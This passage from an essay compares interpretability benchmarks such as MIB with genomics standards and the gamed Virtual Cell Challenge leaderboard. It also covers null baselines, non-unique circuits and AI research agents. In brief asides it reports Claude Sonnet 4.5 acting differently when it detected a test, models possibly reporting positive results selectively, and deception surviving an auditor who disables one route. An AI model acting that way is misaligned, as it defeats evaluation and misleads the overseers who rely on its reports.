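The same calculation for method B gives a CPR of 1.22 and a CMD of 0.32. B scores better on CPR, and A scores better on CMD. B's circuits are better at the task, but at 50% the gap is twice as large as in the model they are supposed to explain. Researchers had used "faithfulness" for both goals, and Mueller and colleagues separated them for this reason.

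### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a contest in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other track.

One circuit team averaged the results of several existing methods. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. The third scored whole paths through the model instead of single connections. Some of the results on the private prompts were:

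| Task and model | CPR: best existing method | CPR: best entry | CMD: best existing method | CMD: best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 2.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 1.87 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

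Arad and colleagues describe "notable performance gains", which is fair for CPR on most versions of the Mary and John task. CMD had almost no room to improve there because existing methods already scored close to zero. On the colour questions with Llama, the only entry did much worse than the existing methods.

The results also have many gaps. The team that discarded unstable connections reported CMD for nine of the 11 combinations of task and model, and the other two teams covered only three each. Limited computing power may be one reason, because most of the missing combinations involved the larger models.

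In the second track, the team extended DAS with non-linear calculations. With Llama, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70% on questions about which country a city is in, but did not improve on the carry-the-one test (53%, compared with 54% before). The rankings are still open to new entries.

### Participants, judges and answers

MIB has had far fewer participants than CASP, which is unsurprising for a benchmark in its first year. Two of the four teams shared eight of their nine members. With so few people involved, a method's absence from the rankings is weak evidence about its quality.

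The judges were less independent too. Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov helped organise the shared task and co-wrote the entry with the strongest CMD scores. Four of that entry's seven authors had helped create MIB. CASP bars assessors from entering a category they are judging. The overlap probably did not affect MIB's scores, since software calculates them from the uploaded circuits. But people still choose the measures and describe the results, and outsiders would have been better placed to decide whether the gains were notable. In some categories, CASP has two teams judge the same predictions, but a small field may struggle to find even one team of experts with no entry of its own.

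The biggest difference is what counts as a correct answer. CASP compares a prediction with a measurement of a real molecule, whose shape doesn't depend on anyone's prediction. The measurements have errors, and in 2024 an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of the measurements. But the errors don't depend on which prediction method a group used.

MIB has no such measurement for its language models. It scores how closely a circuit agrees with the full model when the server replaces everything outside the circuit in a particular way. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name in the Mary and John sentence with a random one, the circuit has to distinguish Mary from a stranger rather than from John. They also found that circuits score better when researchers find them using the same kind of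 replacement as the server, so part of a high score comes from matching the test.

The private prompts therefore protect against fewer problems than CASP's secrecy does. They can reveal that a circuit works only for the names in the public data, but not that it gives the right output by a route the model does not normally use, because the private test makes the same kind of replacement as the public one.

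The second track has a similar problem. A flexible enough method can learn to calculate a variable itself and then appear to find it in the model. Arad and colleagues cite evidence for this and say the non-linear entries need further checks.

The model with the planted circuit is the only case in MIB with a known answer, and the methods ranked differently on it. Exact activation patching, which tests connections one at a time, had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, at 0.02. On the planted circuit, it scored 0.28 out of 1 at telling true connections from false ones, worse than random guessing, which scored 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples. If so, the low score reflects how they ran the method more than the method itself, but the problem was not visible in the faithfulness score on GPT-2 small.

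## The Virtual Cell Challenge: a leaderboard that participants gamed

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, modelled its Virtual Cell Challenge on CASP. Participants predict how a cell's gene expression changes when researchers switch off one gene. Laboratories can measure this directly, but not for every gene in every kind of cell. Arc launched the contest in June 2025 with a first prize of $100,000. Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu said at the time that the approach behind AlphaFold could also work for cells (Arc Institute, 2025).

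More than 5,000 people from 114 countries registered. Over 1,200 teams submitted results and over 300 made a final entry, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. By October, some teams had found they could climb the leaderboard without predicting anything about cells.

### The data and the score

Arc silenced 300 genes, one per cell, in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. The article that announced the contest, which Zhang, in *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025*, reproduces, divides the genes like this:

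| Silenced genes | What Arc did with the measurements |
|---|---|
| 150 | Gave them to participants for training |
| 50 | Kept them secret and used them to score one submission per team per day on a public leaderboard |
| 100 | Kept them secret for the final ranking, and released this part of the task a week before the deadline |

Arc scored the predictions on three metrics:

- **Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average gap between predicted and measured expression over about 18,000 genes. Lower is better.
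- **Differential expression score (DES)** is the share of the genes that really changed that the prediction also identifies. If a prediction names too many genes, the software keeps only those with the largest predicted changes.
- **Perturbation discrimination score (PDS)** measures whether the predicted effect of silencing a gene is closer to the true effect of silencing that gene than to the true effects of silencing others. The closest possible rank scores 1, the worst scores 0, and guessing scores about 0.5.

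Arc compared each result with a baseline that predicts the same thing for every silenced gene, namely the average effect in the training data. lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, gives the baseline's results as 0.027 for MAE, 0.106 for DES and 0.514 for PDS. Each metric then became a number between 0 (no better than the baseline) and 1 (perfect):

D = (DES − 0.106) / (1 − 0.106)

P = (PDS − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514)

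M = (0.027 − MAE) / 0.027

The final score was the average of the three, after Arc replaced any negative number with zero. For example, one student team had a DES of 0.18, a PDS of 0.61 and an MAE of 0.036. That gives D = 0.08, P = 0.20 and M = −0.33. With M set to zero, the average is 0.093, or 9.3 on the leaderboard's scale of 100. If Arc had kept M negative, the same entry would have scored about −1.7.

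Almost every model did worse than the baseline on MAE. Silencing one gene leaves most others nearly unchanged, so the baseline's average prediction is hard to beat. A very bad MAE lowered a team's score no more than a slightly bad one, so teams could ignore MAE. They also had a reason to concentrate on PDS, because a gain of 0.1 there added 6.9 points, compared with 3.7 for the same gain in DES.

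### Multiplying a prediction by ten

In an invented example, silencing gene A changes three other genes by +4, −2 and 0, while silencing gene B changes them by +1, 0 and +1. A model predicts +1, −1 and +1 for gene A. PDS calculates the distance between two sets of changes by adding up the absolute differences.

| Prediction for gene A | Distance to A's true effect | Distance to B's true effect | PDS | Average error per gene |
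|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| +10, −10, +10 | 6 + 8 + 10 = 24 | 9 + 10 + 9 = 28 | 1 | 8 |

Multiplying the whole prediction by ten matches it to the right gene instead of the wrong one, even though the scaled prediction contains no new information about either gene and its error is almost five times as large. Lapierre reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the winning entry's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's, and that this was the lowest among the top ten. Without the rule about negative numbers, all of the top 50 would have scored below zero overall.

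The trick can be defended because enlarging a prediction brings out real information that Arc's original distance measure hides. In *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used measured effects from a leukaemia cell line as predictions for Arc's stem cells, covering 115 silenced genes. These predictions scored only slightly above 0.5 on Arc's version of PDS, but nearly 0.8 when the score used cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the changes. The paper also shows mathematically that enlarging a prediction makes Arc's PDS depend increasingly on whether the signs are right, especially for the genes that change most.

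They conclude that the effect comes from the geometry, not from "hacking". They had a stake in this conclusion because their team came third with a model whose multiplier was chosen to suit PDS. But the mathematics is sound, and a random prediction would gain nothing on average from this trick.

### Finding the changed genes without a model

DES was easier to exploit. Chu's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* describes how a group of students did it. They noticed that the same genes kept appearing as changed in the training data, some for about 100 of the 150 silenced genes, and that most of these were already very active in untreated cells. Arc had also told participants how many cells it had measured for each hidden gene and how much RNA it had counted in them, which gave a rough idea of how many genes had changed. So the students estimated that number and named that many of the most active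 genes. This raised their DES to 0.239, more than twice the baseline. Someone using a model in place of the experiment would not have the cell counts, because they come from the experiment.

Other teams got a similar result by accident or design when they submitted untreated cells as raw counts and "silenced" cells as logarithms. Here is a simplified version, in which silencing has no effect at all:

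| Gene | Untreated cells, raw count | "Silenced" cells, log(count + 1) | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very active | 1,000 | 6.9 | 145-fold |
| Moderately active | 10 | 2.4 | 4.2-fold |
| Barely active | 1 | 0.69 | 1.4-fold |

Every gene now seems to have changed, so the software keeps the genes with the largest changes. These are the most active genes and also the most likely to be right. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that random data sometimes beat the top models after transformations like this.

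Arc updated its software to reject entries that mixed the two scales. Chu then found a way round the check, which was to set all the untreated cells close to zero and submit the same average cell for every silenced gene. On the training data this scored 10.19, with a DES of 0.32. (The final phase had begun by then, so Chu could not try it on the leaderboard.)

An entry that made no distinction between any two genes got a DES of 0.32, not far below the score of a repeated experiment. To estimate what a repeat would score, Lapierre split the cells for each silenced gene into two halves and scored one half as a prediction of the other. The DES was about 0.39. Many of the genes counted as changed had almost no RNA in either group, and one or two stray reads were enough to make them count.

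### What Arc did and what the metrics' defenders say

The announcement had promised minimum thresholds on all three metrics, to discourage models that did well on one at the expense of the others. Arc did not apply them that way. The organisers explained on the contest's chat server, in a message lcmchris quotes, that a model below the baseline on one metric might still be better on the others. They did correct a coding error that made PDS ignore whether expression rose or fell. The correction lowered the student team's score from 9.4 to 5.8.

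Arc decided that changing the formula during the contest would be unfair, so it instead added a second prize of $100,000 for the entry with the best average rank on seven metrics among the 50 highest-scoring entries. Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won it. The main prize went to a team from BioMap Research, which combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team said that purely AI-based methods had not consistently beaten statistical baselines on DES and MAE, and Arc reached much the same conclusion about the whole field.

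Turbine, a company whose team came 15th with a kind of regression first described in 1970, defends the metrics in *How did we get a regression model to the top*. It considers them a reasonable first attempt that captured different aspects of a prediction, and argues that no general-purpose metric can be right until people agree on what the predictions are for. This is a fair defence of having three imperfect metrics, but it does not justify setting negative scores to zero, which disabled the one metric that would have penalised the tricks.

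### The 2026 round

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a harder task and a broader score:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | One line of stem cells | Six lines from different tissues |
| Data that Arc supplied from those cells | Untreated cells and the effects of silencing 150 genes | Untreated cells only |
| Final test | 100 further genes in the same cells | Three of the six lines, which the leaderboard did not use |
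| Metrics | Three | Six |

Researchers cannot easily silence genes in rare cells or in diseased cells that die outside the body. Arc used unfamiliar cells because a model that could transfer results to these hard-to-test cells would save more work than one that filled gaps in a finished experiment.

The results came out in November. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the next five teams were within 0.02 of it. Illumina (2026) credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of measurements of this kind. FlowState had only public data, which it assembled from 128 studies. The rules let teams train on any data, so the scores cannot show how much of Illumina's lead came from its method and how much from its data.

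All of the top five started from measured effects in other cells and adjusted them. Public data from two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 silenced genes. The adjustments were weak. Arc found that the predictions of the ten best models on the leaderboard for the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured effects. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said at the award event that the models did not yet add much beyond looking up the result in another cell line.

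Some artefacts also remained after the redesign. Silencing a gene typically changed the expression of 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 changes in the leaderboard data. Arc found that two entries with the same average predictions could have scores 0.004 apart if they generated the individual cells differently, about twice the 0.002 gap between third and fourth place.

### Three separate faults

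Critics of the 2025 contest often discuss its problems together, but they have different remedies.

The formula is at fault for rewarding artefacts, and better formulas exist. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing only directions, or rescaling each prediction to the same total size as the true effect before measuring distances. The second option is much stricter. The leukaemia data scored close to 0.5 under it, even though they were real measurements. Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* discusses proposals to give more weight to the genes that respond to one particular perturbation, which would stop a model from scoring well with the same answer every time. But the weights depend on the dataset and how researchers split it, so scores from different studies are harder to compare.

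Public feedback lets teams select for luck even when the scoring formula is good. Suppose a team tries 100 equally good versions of a model, and luck moves each score up or down by about half a point. The best of the 100 will appear about 1.25 points better than the rest, and the team will choose it. A hidden final test removes this advantage. In 2026, scores on the leaderboard and the final test agreed well across 638 teams, but the order of the leaderboard's top 20 changed considerably. Tuning to the leaderboard could explain the change, though close scores and different cell lines would also reshuffle the ranking.

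Hiding the test data does not remove the scoring artefacts. Arc scored the final 100 genes with the same formula as the leaderboard, so a prediction multiplied by ten scored well on both. MIB's private prompts have the same limitation.

The hardest fault to fix is that people haven't agreed what the predictions are for. CASP measures how far predicted atoms are from their true positions, and a chemist can tell roughly which uses an error of one ångström would rule out, but nobody can say what a PDS of 0.7 is good for. Lapierre suggests predicting changes in a cell's type or state, which matter more to biologists than the expression of any one gene. Turbine would test whether predictions hold for the outcome a user cares about, such as whether the cells survive. Either change would probably make the contest more useful, but it would also split the contest into several, because a drug company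 and a stem-cell laboratory want different things.

### Interpretability scores that a random network can pass

Interpretability has scores with similar weaknesses, although no prize money depends on them. One is the labelling score for SAE features, which measures how well a feature's label predicts where else the feature will be active. A high score seems to show that the SAE has found concepts the network uses.

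Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. Features from the random copies received similar labelling scores, and other standard measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar. One likely reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. If a random network only preserves which word was in the input, an SAE can still find an easily labelled feature for the word "Paris".

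The labelling score cannot distinguish a feature the network learned from one that was already in the text, so this doesn't prove that features from trained models are meaningless.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A scan measures thousands of small regions, and when the analysis didn't correct for testing so many, some of the salmon's regions appeared to respond. Méloux and colleagues point out that several kinds of interpretability method, including probes and SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

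The simplest such test is a null baseline, the score a method gets when there is nothing to find. Suppose labels predict a feature's activity correctly 80% of the time in a trained model. That result would be fairly good evidence that the model has learned those features if ten random networks scored between 50% and 55%, but no evidence if they scored between 74% and 81%.

The choice of baseline also matters. Attention heads that the model needs for writing any sentence would easily beat 12 heads picked at random, so beating random heads wouldn't show that the Eiffel Tower circuit is specific to landmarks. Researchers would also have to disable the circuit on unrelated sentences and find that little changes.

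A circuit can pass these tests and still depend on arbitrary details of the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied EAP-IG, a popular method that estimates the importance of all of a model's connections at once instead of patching them one by one. They repeated the search with different samples of prompts, reworded prompts, other settings and added noise. The circuits varied a great deal in structure and were sensitive to the settings.

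Measuring faithfulness would not necessarily reveal this. If two searches each return 100 connections and share 40, they contain 160 different connections in total, so the overlap is 40/160 = 0.25. Both circuits could still have a faithfulness of 0.9, because a large model may have several routes to the same answer. Readers of a paper based on only one search would have no reason to doubt that its 100 connections were the explanation.

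### Safeguards that would have worked

Null baselines have the strongest support from both fields, but only if failing them is penalized. Arc had a sensible baseline from the start but did not penalize entries for doing worse than it on MAE, no matter how much worse. An SAE paper would make the same mistake if it reported the score for a random network in an appendix and then described the SAE's features as the model's concepts.

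Using several metrics makes a leaderboard only somewhat harder to game. Turbine found that one of the four metrics Arc added for the second prize gave unexpectedly high scores to predictions based on averages, and models in 2026 still predicted hundreds of spurious changes despite being scored on six metrics. But a trick has to work on most of the metrics at once to win, and Arc's second prize went to a different team from the first.

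Arc scheduled its revisions between rounds, so it could make changes that would have been unfair in the middle of one. It released the 2026 rules about nine months after the first contest ended, and by then participants had publicly described most of the contest's faults. Annual contests such as the one based on MIB could revise their scoring in the same way.

Organisers could also find some of these faults before anyone competes. Arc could have tested its scoring with the same prediction for every gene, with random data, and with a real prediction multiplied by ten. The equivalent test entries for an interpretability benchmark are an SAE trained on a random network and a randomly chosen circuit. If either scores well, the benchmark isn't ready.

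## Where the comparison between genomics and interpretability fails

Testing a method on a random network can show that a score is too easy to earn, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that both score well. Geneticists rarely have this problem with a DNA sequence. Each copy of a chromosome has one letter at each position, and Genome in a Bottle's answer key depends on this. If two laboratories read different letters at the same position on the same copy, at least one of them has made a mistake.

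Interpretability researchers also start from exact data, because anyone can read every weight and activation of an open model. But they disagree about whether a given direction in the activations is a feature, or whether a given group of components is a mechanism.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation. They used networks so small that a computer could try nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two of the many ways to build XOR from simpler steps:

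| Inputs | Steps 1: OR, AND | Result: OR but not AND | Steps 2: only first, only second | Result: either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The results are identical, so researchers have to look at the neurons, and these can be ambiguous too. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activations in the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron fits OR perfectly if a researcher counts everything above 0.5 as "on", and it fits AND perfectly if the cut-off is 1.5.

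In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour without error. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network, and both matched perfectly, in 159 different mappings. The count treats the same algorithm in a different place as a new explanation, so it overstates the number of different ideas. But none of the networks they trained had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one.

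Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same thing in GPT-2, using the sentence about Mary and John. They searched for a small subnetwork that could do the task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, yet both gave the right name every time.

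Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has no single mechanism for this task. A more cautious reading is that their search found ways GPT-2's parts could do the task, which may differ from how GPT-2 normally does it. The search could choose among roughly 32,500 connections, and it tested each subnetwork with every other connection set to zero, which never happens in ordinary use. One of their results also complicates their conclusion. When they removed either subnetwork, the rest of the model did slightly worse than a coin toss, even though most of the other subnetwork remained.

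Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a narrower question that exhaustive testing could answer. One riddle about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", but answering it requires first identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character into the model's run on the riddle, and the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". This kind of switch worked for 28 of 32 combinations of riddle and model, across three families of small models. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer.

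Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was unsure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was confident. Explanations may be less arbitrary when a model is confident in its answer. But Yavuz chose the cutoff between "unsure" and "confident" after seeing some of the data, and looked for alternatives only within the 12 selected neurons.

A task may not be a natural unit either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and found only 43 pairs in which each variant's circuit also worked on the other. Results also depend on the size of a circuit's components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components are consistent across examples, but disabling them harms other tasks as much as their own. Circuits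 made of neurons are less consistent, but disabling them harms their own task more than others.

For some purposes, this is not a problem. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control a model. But it is a problem for someone who wants to rule out a behaviour. If a model can deceive users by two routes, it can still deceive them after an auditor finds and disables one.

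*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points to a similar problem in biology called degeneracy, in which structurally different parts do the same job. Geneticists agreed on the genome's sequence long before they agreed on what each gene does, and curators still revise the Gene Ontology constantly. So the comparison between genomics and interpretability fails for reference answers like Genome in a Bottle's, but it works better for databases of provisional annotations.

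### Models go out of date

Human genes barely change in a researcher's lifetime, so an old measurement of the gene U2AF1 still applies to it, whereas language models have successors within months. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that does interpretability research. The study used three versions of Claude: Opus 4.7 to run the case studies, Opus 4.8 to compare research ideas, and Opus 5 to help judge the results.

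In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) complain that interest in a model drops sharply once another beats it on a leaderboard, even if many people still use it. In reply to the worry about model turnover, they cite induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Researchers studied these heads in small models, and Biecek and colleagues say the heads remain relevant to GPT-4, while the benchmarks GPT-2 mastered in 2019 do not. That is plausible, but only OpenAI can look inside GPT-4 to check.

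An open model can be preserved unchanged, whereas laboratory cell lines mutate as they grow. GPT-2's weights are the same as they were in 2019. The difficulty is keeping the tools up to date. Chen and colleagues reported their main results on GPT-2 because it was the only model that all the earlier methods supported. Newer designs can also break a method's assumptions. Barez and colleagues point out that in models with many sub-networks, such as Mixtral, patching one layer may change which sub-networks the later layers use. It is then hard to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the rerouting.

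When RNA sequencing replaced microarrays, the genes stayed the same, so researchers could measure one sample with both and compare the results. But when interpretability researchers move to a new model and adapt their method to it, either change could explain a different result.

### Private models and the Bermuda Principles

In 1996 the leaders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed on rules for sharing data, known as the Bermuda Principles. Sequencing centres put new DNA sequences longer than about 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours, for anyone to use. The rule worked largely because funders could make it a condition of their grants.

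Nobody has that power over the companies that build the strongest language models, because they fund their own models and sell access to them. Outsiders can send prompts to these models but can't read their activations. For example, Wang and colleagues' system found that GPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes confuse facts with other people's beliefs. If a prompt says that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may give Los Angeles as the real location. To trace how the components responsible for these mistakes formed during training, the system had to use Pythia and OLMo, two open model families whose developers also publish copies saved partway through training.

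It then strengthened those components to correct the mistakes. The net gain was 15.3% in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 8.8% in one with 1 billion, and 3.5% in one with 2.8 billion. The larger models may have had fewer mistakes left to fix, but given this trend, the result may not carry over to a model hundreds of times larger.

A Bermuda rule for model weights would also carry risks that the original did not. Barez and colleagues warn that even a published analysis of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers avoid triggering the refusal. Model weights are more like patient data than like the reference genome. Geneticists who want individual patients' records usually have to apply to a committee and accept conditions on their use. A company could offer similarly controlled access without handing over its weights, since NDIF already lets researchers experiment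 on models without receiving the weights.

### Who pays for interpretability

The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion, most of it public money, and the databases and software that followed received government grants for decades. Interpretability has some public support, including the US grant for NDIF and the French research grants behind the study by Méloux and colleagues. Much of its other funding comes from philanthropy and from AI companies, which employ their own interpretability teams. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability.

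A figure for total interpretability funding is hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* urges Congress to fund the research through grants, prizes and tax credits, but proposes no budget.

The philanthropic money depends on the belief that understanding models will reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people who worry about such a catastrophe already doubt this, and warn that generous resources could disappear if their view prevails. Public money can also stop, as it did for CASP, but medical research agencies were unlikely to lose interest in genes altogether.

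### When AI agents run the experiments

The founders of Galaxy wanted to help biologists who couldn't write code, but AI agents may run a growing share of interpretability experiments without a human. Wang and colleagues' system, Mechanist, has separate agents to propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, check the result and decide what to revise. The agents can use a map of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 standard methods.

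To test it, Wang and colleagues chose 16 recent papers and gave the system only the claim from each one, without the paper or its code. It had to design and run an experiment to check the claim. Three human experts then scored the work:

| What the experts scored | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

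These scores were about 9–13% higher than those of Claude Code, a general programming agent, and 31–38% higher than those of AI Scientist, an earlier research system. The scores measure how sound the work was, so they don't mean that 87% of the papers' claims held up. Mechanist scored 90.3% on research about models that handle images as well as text, but 67.4% on safety.

AI Scientist often failed for mundane reasons, such as unusual file layouts, missing software and wrong paths to the models. Bioconductor's common formats and dependency rules address these problems, so such standards may matter more for agents than they did for people. Web forms and menus matter less because an agent can write the code, though people still need to inspect what it did.

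Shared defaults could also do more harm. Thousands of agents that use the same 32 methods and the same underlying language model may all repeat one mistake, as may research groups that download the same SAE. Barez and colleagues describe this risk of errors spreading through an automated system, and add that language models may report positive results selectively. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, the gaps between the three systems were larger when human experts scored them than when language models did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts noticed subtler errors. They recommend that people keep setting the goals and success criteria, although the system can run without human input.

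The bottleneck therefore moves from running experiments to deciding which results to believe. The standard comparison with random components is not enough to decide this. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model chose between two capital cities. Switching off 12 selected neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions also did almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they probably carried no information about any particular city. An agent that ran only the random comparison could produce thousands of findings like this.

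### Disputes over aims and membership

Geneticists who studied cancer and geneticists who studied evolution had different goals but needed the same sequence. Interpretability researchers with different goals may need different outputs. Of the six research programmes that Barez and colleagues describe, ambitious and pragmatic interpretability conflict most directly. Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a model completely, because a partial account can't rule out hidden dangers. Pragmatic interpretability aims for whatever helps make future models safe, even if that means ignoring a model's internals.

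Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, so Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to suppress that awareness and observe the model's behaviour without it. A pragmatic researcher would count this as a success, but an ambitious one would object that nobody had explained how the awareness works. A benchmark has to favour one of these judgements or score them separately.

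There is also disagreement about who belongs to the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- research by people from one community, which grew up around AI safety and online forums
- all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models

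Researchers in language processing had been analysing neural networks for years before a newer interpretability community turned to language models around 2021. Until mid-2023 the newer community shared its work mostly on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many of the older group never saw it. The older group complained that the newcomers were reinventing its methods.

The split hurt research. By 2019 language researchers knew that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. The test on random networks that exposed a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders was not published until 2025. Better contact between the groups might have prompted that test sooner. Relations have since improved, and Saphra co-authored the survey by Barez and colleagues. But a standard would still need support from both groups, and neither has an organization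 that can speak for all its researchers, as the microarray society more or less could in 2001.

### Whether standards would be premature

The best argument for waiting to set standards is that a standard can rely on a theory that later proves false. Chen and colleagues make this complaint about current benchmarks. Some score a circuit by its match to one planted answer, and MIB gives higher scores to small circuits that perform well. Both practices make sense if each task has one essential mechanism, but if a task has many, a method could lose points for finding a real one. The Federation of American Scientists calls standard metrics "potentially premature", yet it also wants government agencies to favour more interpretable AI systems when they buy, which would require a ranking. Once contracts depended on a ranking, companies would have a strong reason to defend it even if it was flawed.

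*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability is of little use for judging models until its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In its hypothetical example, a translation model turns "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes this, but every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might just detect men. Researchers can only tell which by testing it on sentences that separate the two, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

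A rule that requires such a test does not assume that each behaviour has a single mechanism, and neither do most of the proposed reporting rules. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for official scores and rankings than for disclosure. If the field waits and AI agents produce findings faster than people can check them, it will accumulate a large body of work that nobody can compare.

### Lessons from neuroscience, medicine and agriculture

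Biecek and colleagues want a discipline of "model science" and look for precedents outside the human genome. They borrow David Marr's three levels of explanation from cognitive science: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Separating these levels can resolve some disputes, because explanations at different levels need not compete. It doesn't help with the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same kind.

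Neuroscientists sometimes study one individual for a long time. Brenda Milner studied a patient known as H.M. for over fifty years, and his case revealed the role of the hippocampus in forming memories. Averaging over many patients would have hidden that role. Biecek and colleagues want researchers to study single models with similar patience. Interpretability researchers have an advantage, since they can copy a model and damage each copy differently. But neuroscience's methods may be less reliable than its famous cases suggest. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied them to an old computer chip in 2017, they found transistors that only one video game needed, but learned almost nothing from this about how the chip worked.

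Medicine supports the pragmatic side. Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. This worked because human bodies stayed much the same, so experience with earlier patients applied to later ones. But a fix that works on one language model may fail on its successor.

The agricultural precedents are seed banks, standardised field trials and open data. They overlap with genomics, whose databases now follow many of the same principles for sharing data. Field trials add a way for farmers to compare two varieties by their harvests without agreeing on what any gene does. AxBench similarly compares methods by how well they steer a model.

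Biecek and colleagues propose a shared catalogue of findings, a site like Wikipedia run by a non-profit group that no AI company controls. Each entry would record one finding about one version of a model. Their precedent is from computer security, where MITRE ATT&CK publicly catalogues the techniques hackers use. The software hackers attack changes constantly, as AI models do, but the catalogue has stayed useful because its maintainers keep updating it and many techniques work on more than one program. An interpretability catalogue would likewise need many mechanisms to appear in more than one model, and its contributors would need to agree on what to call them.
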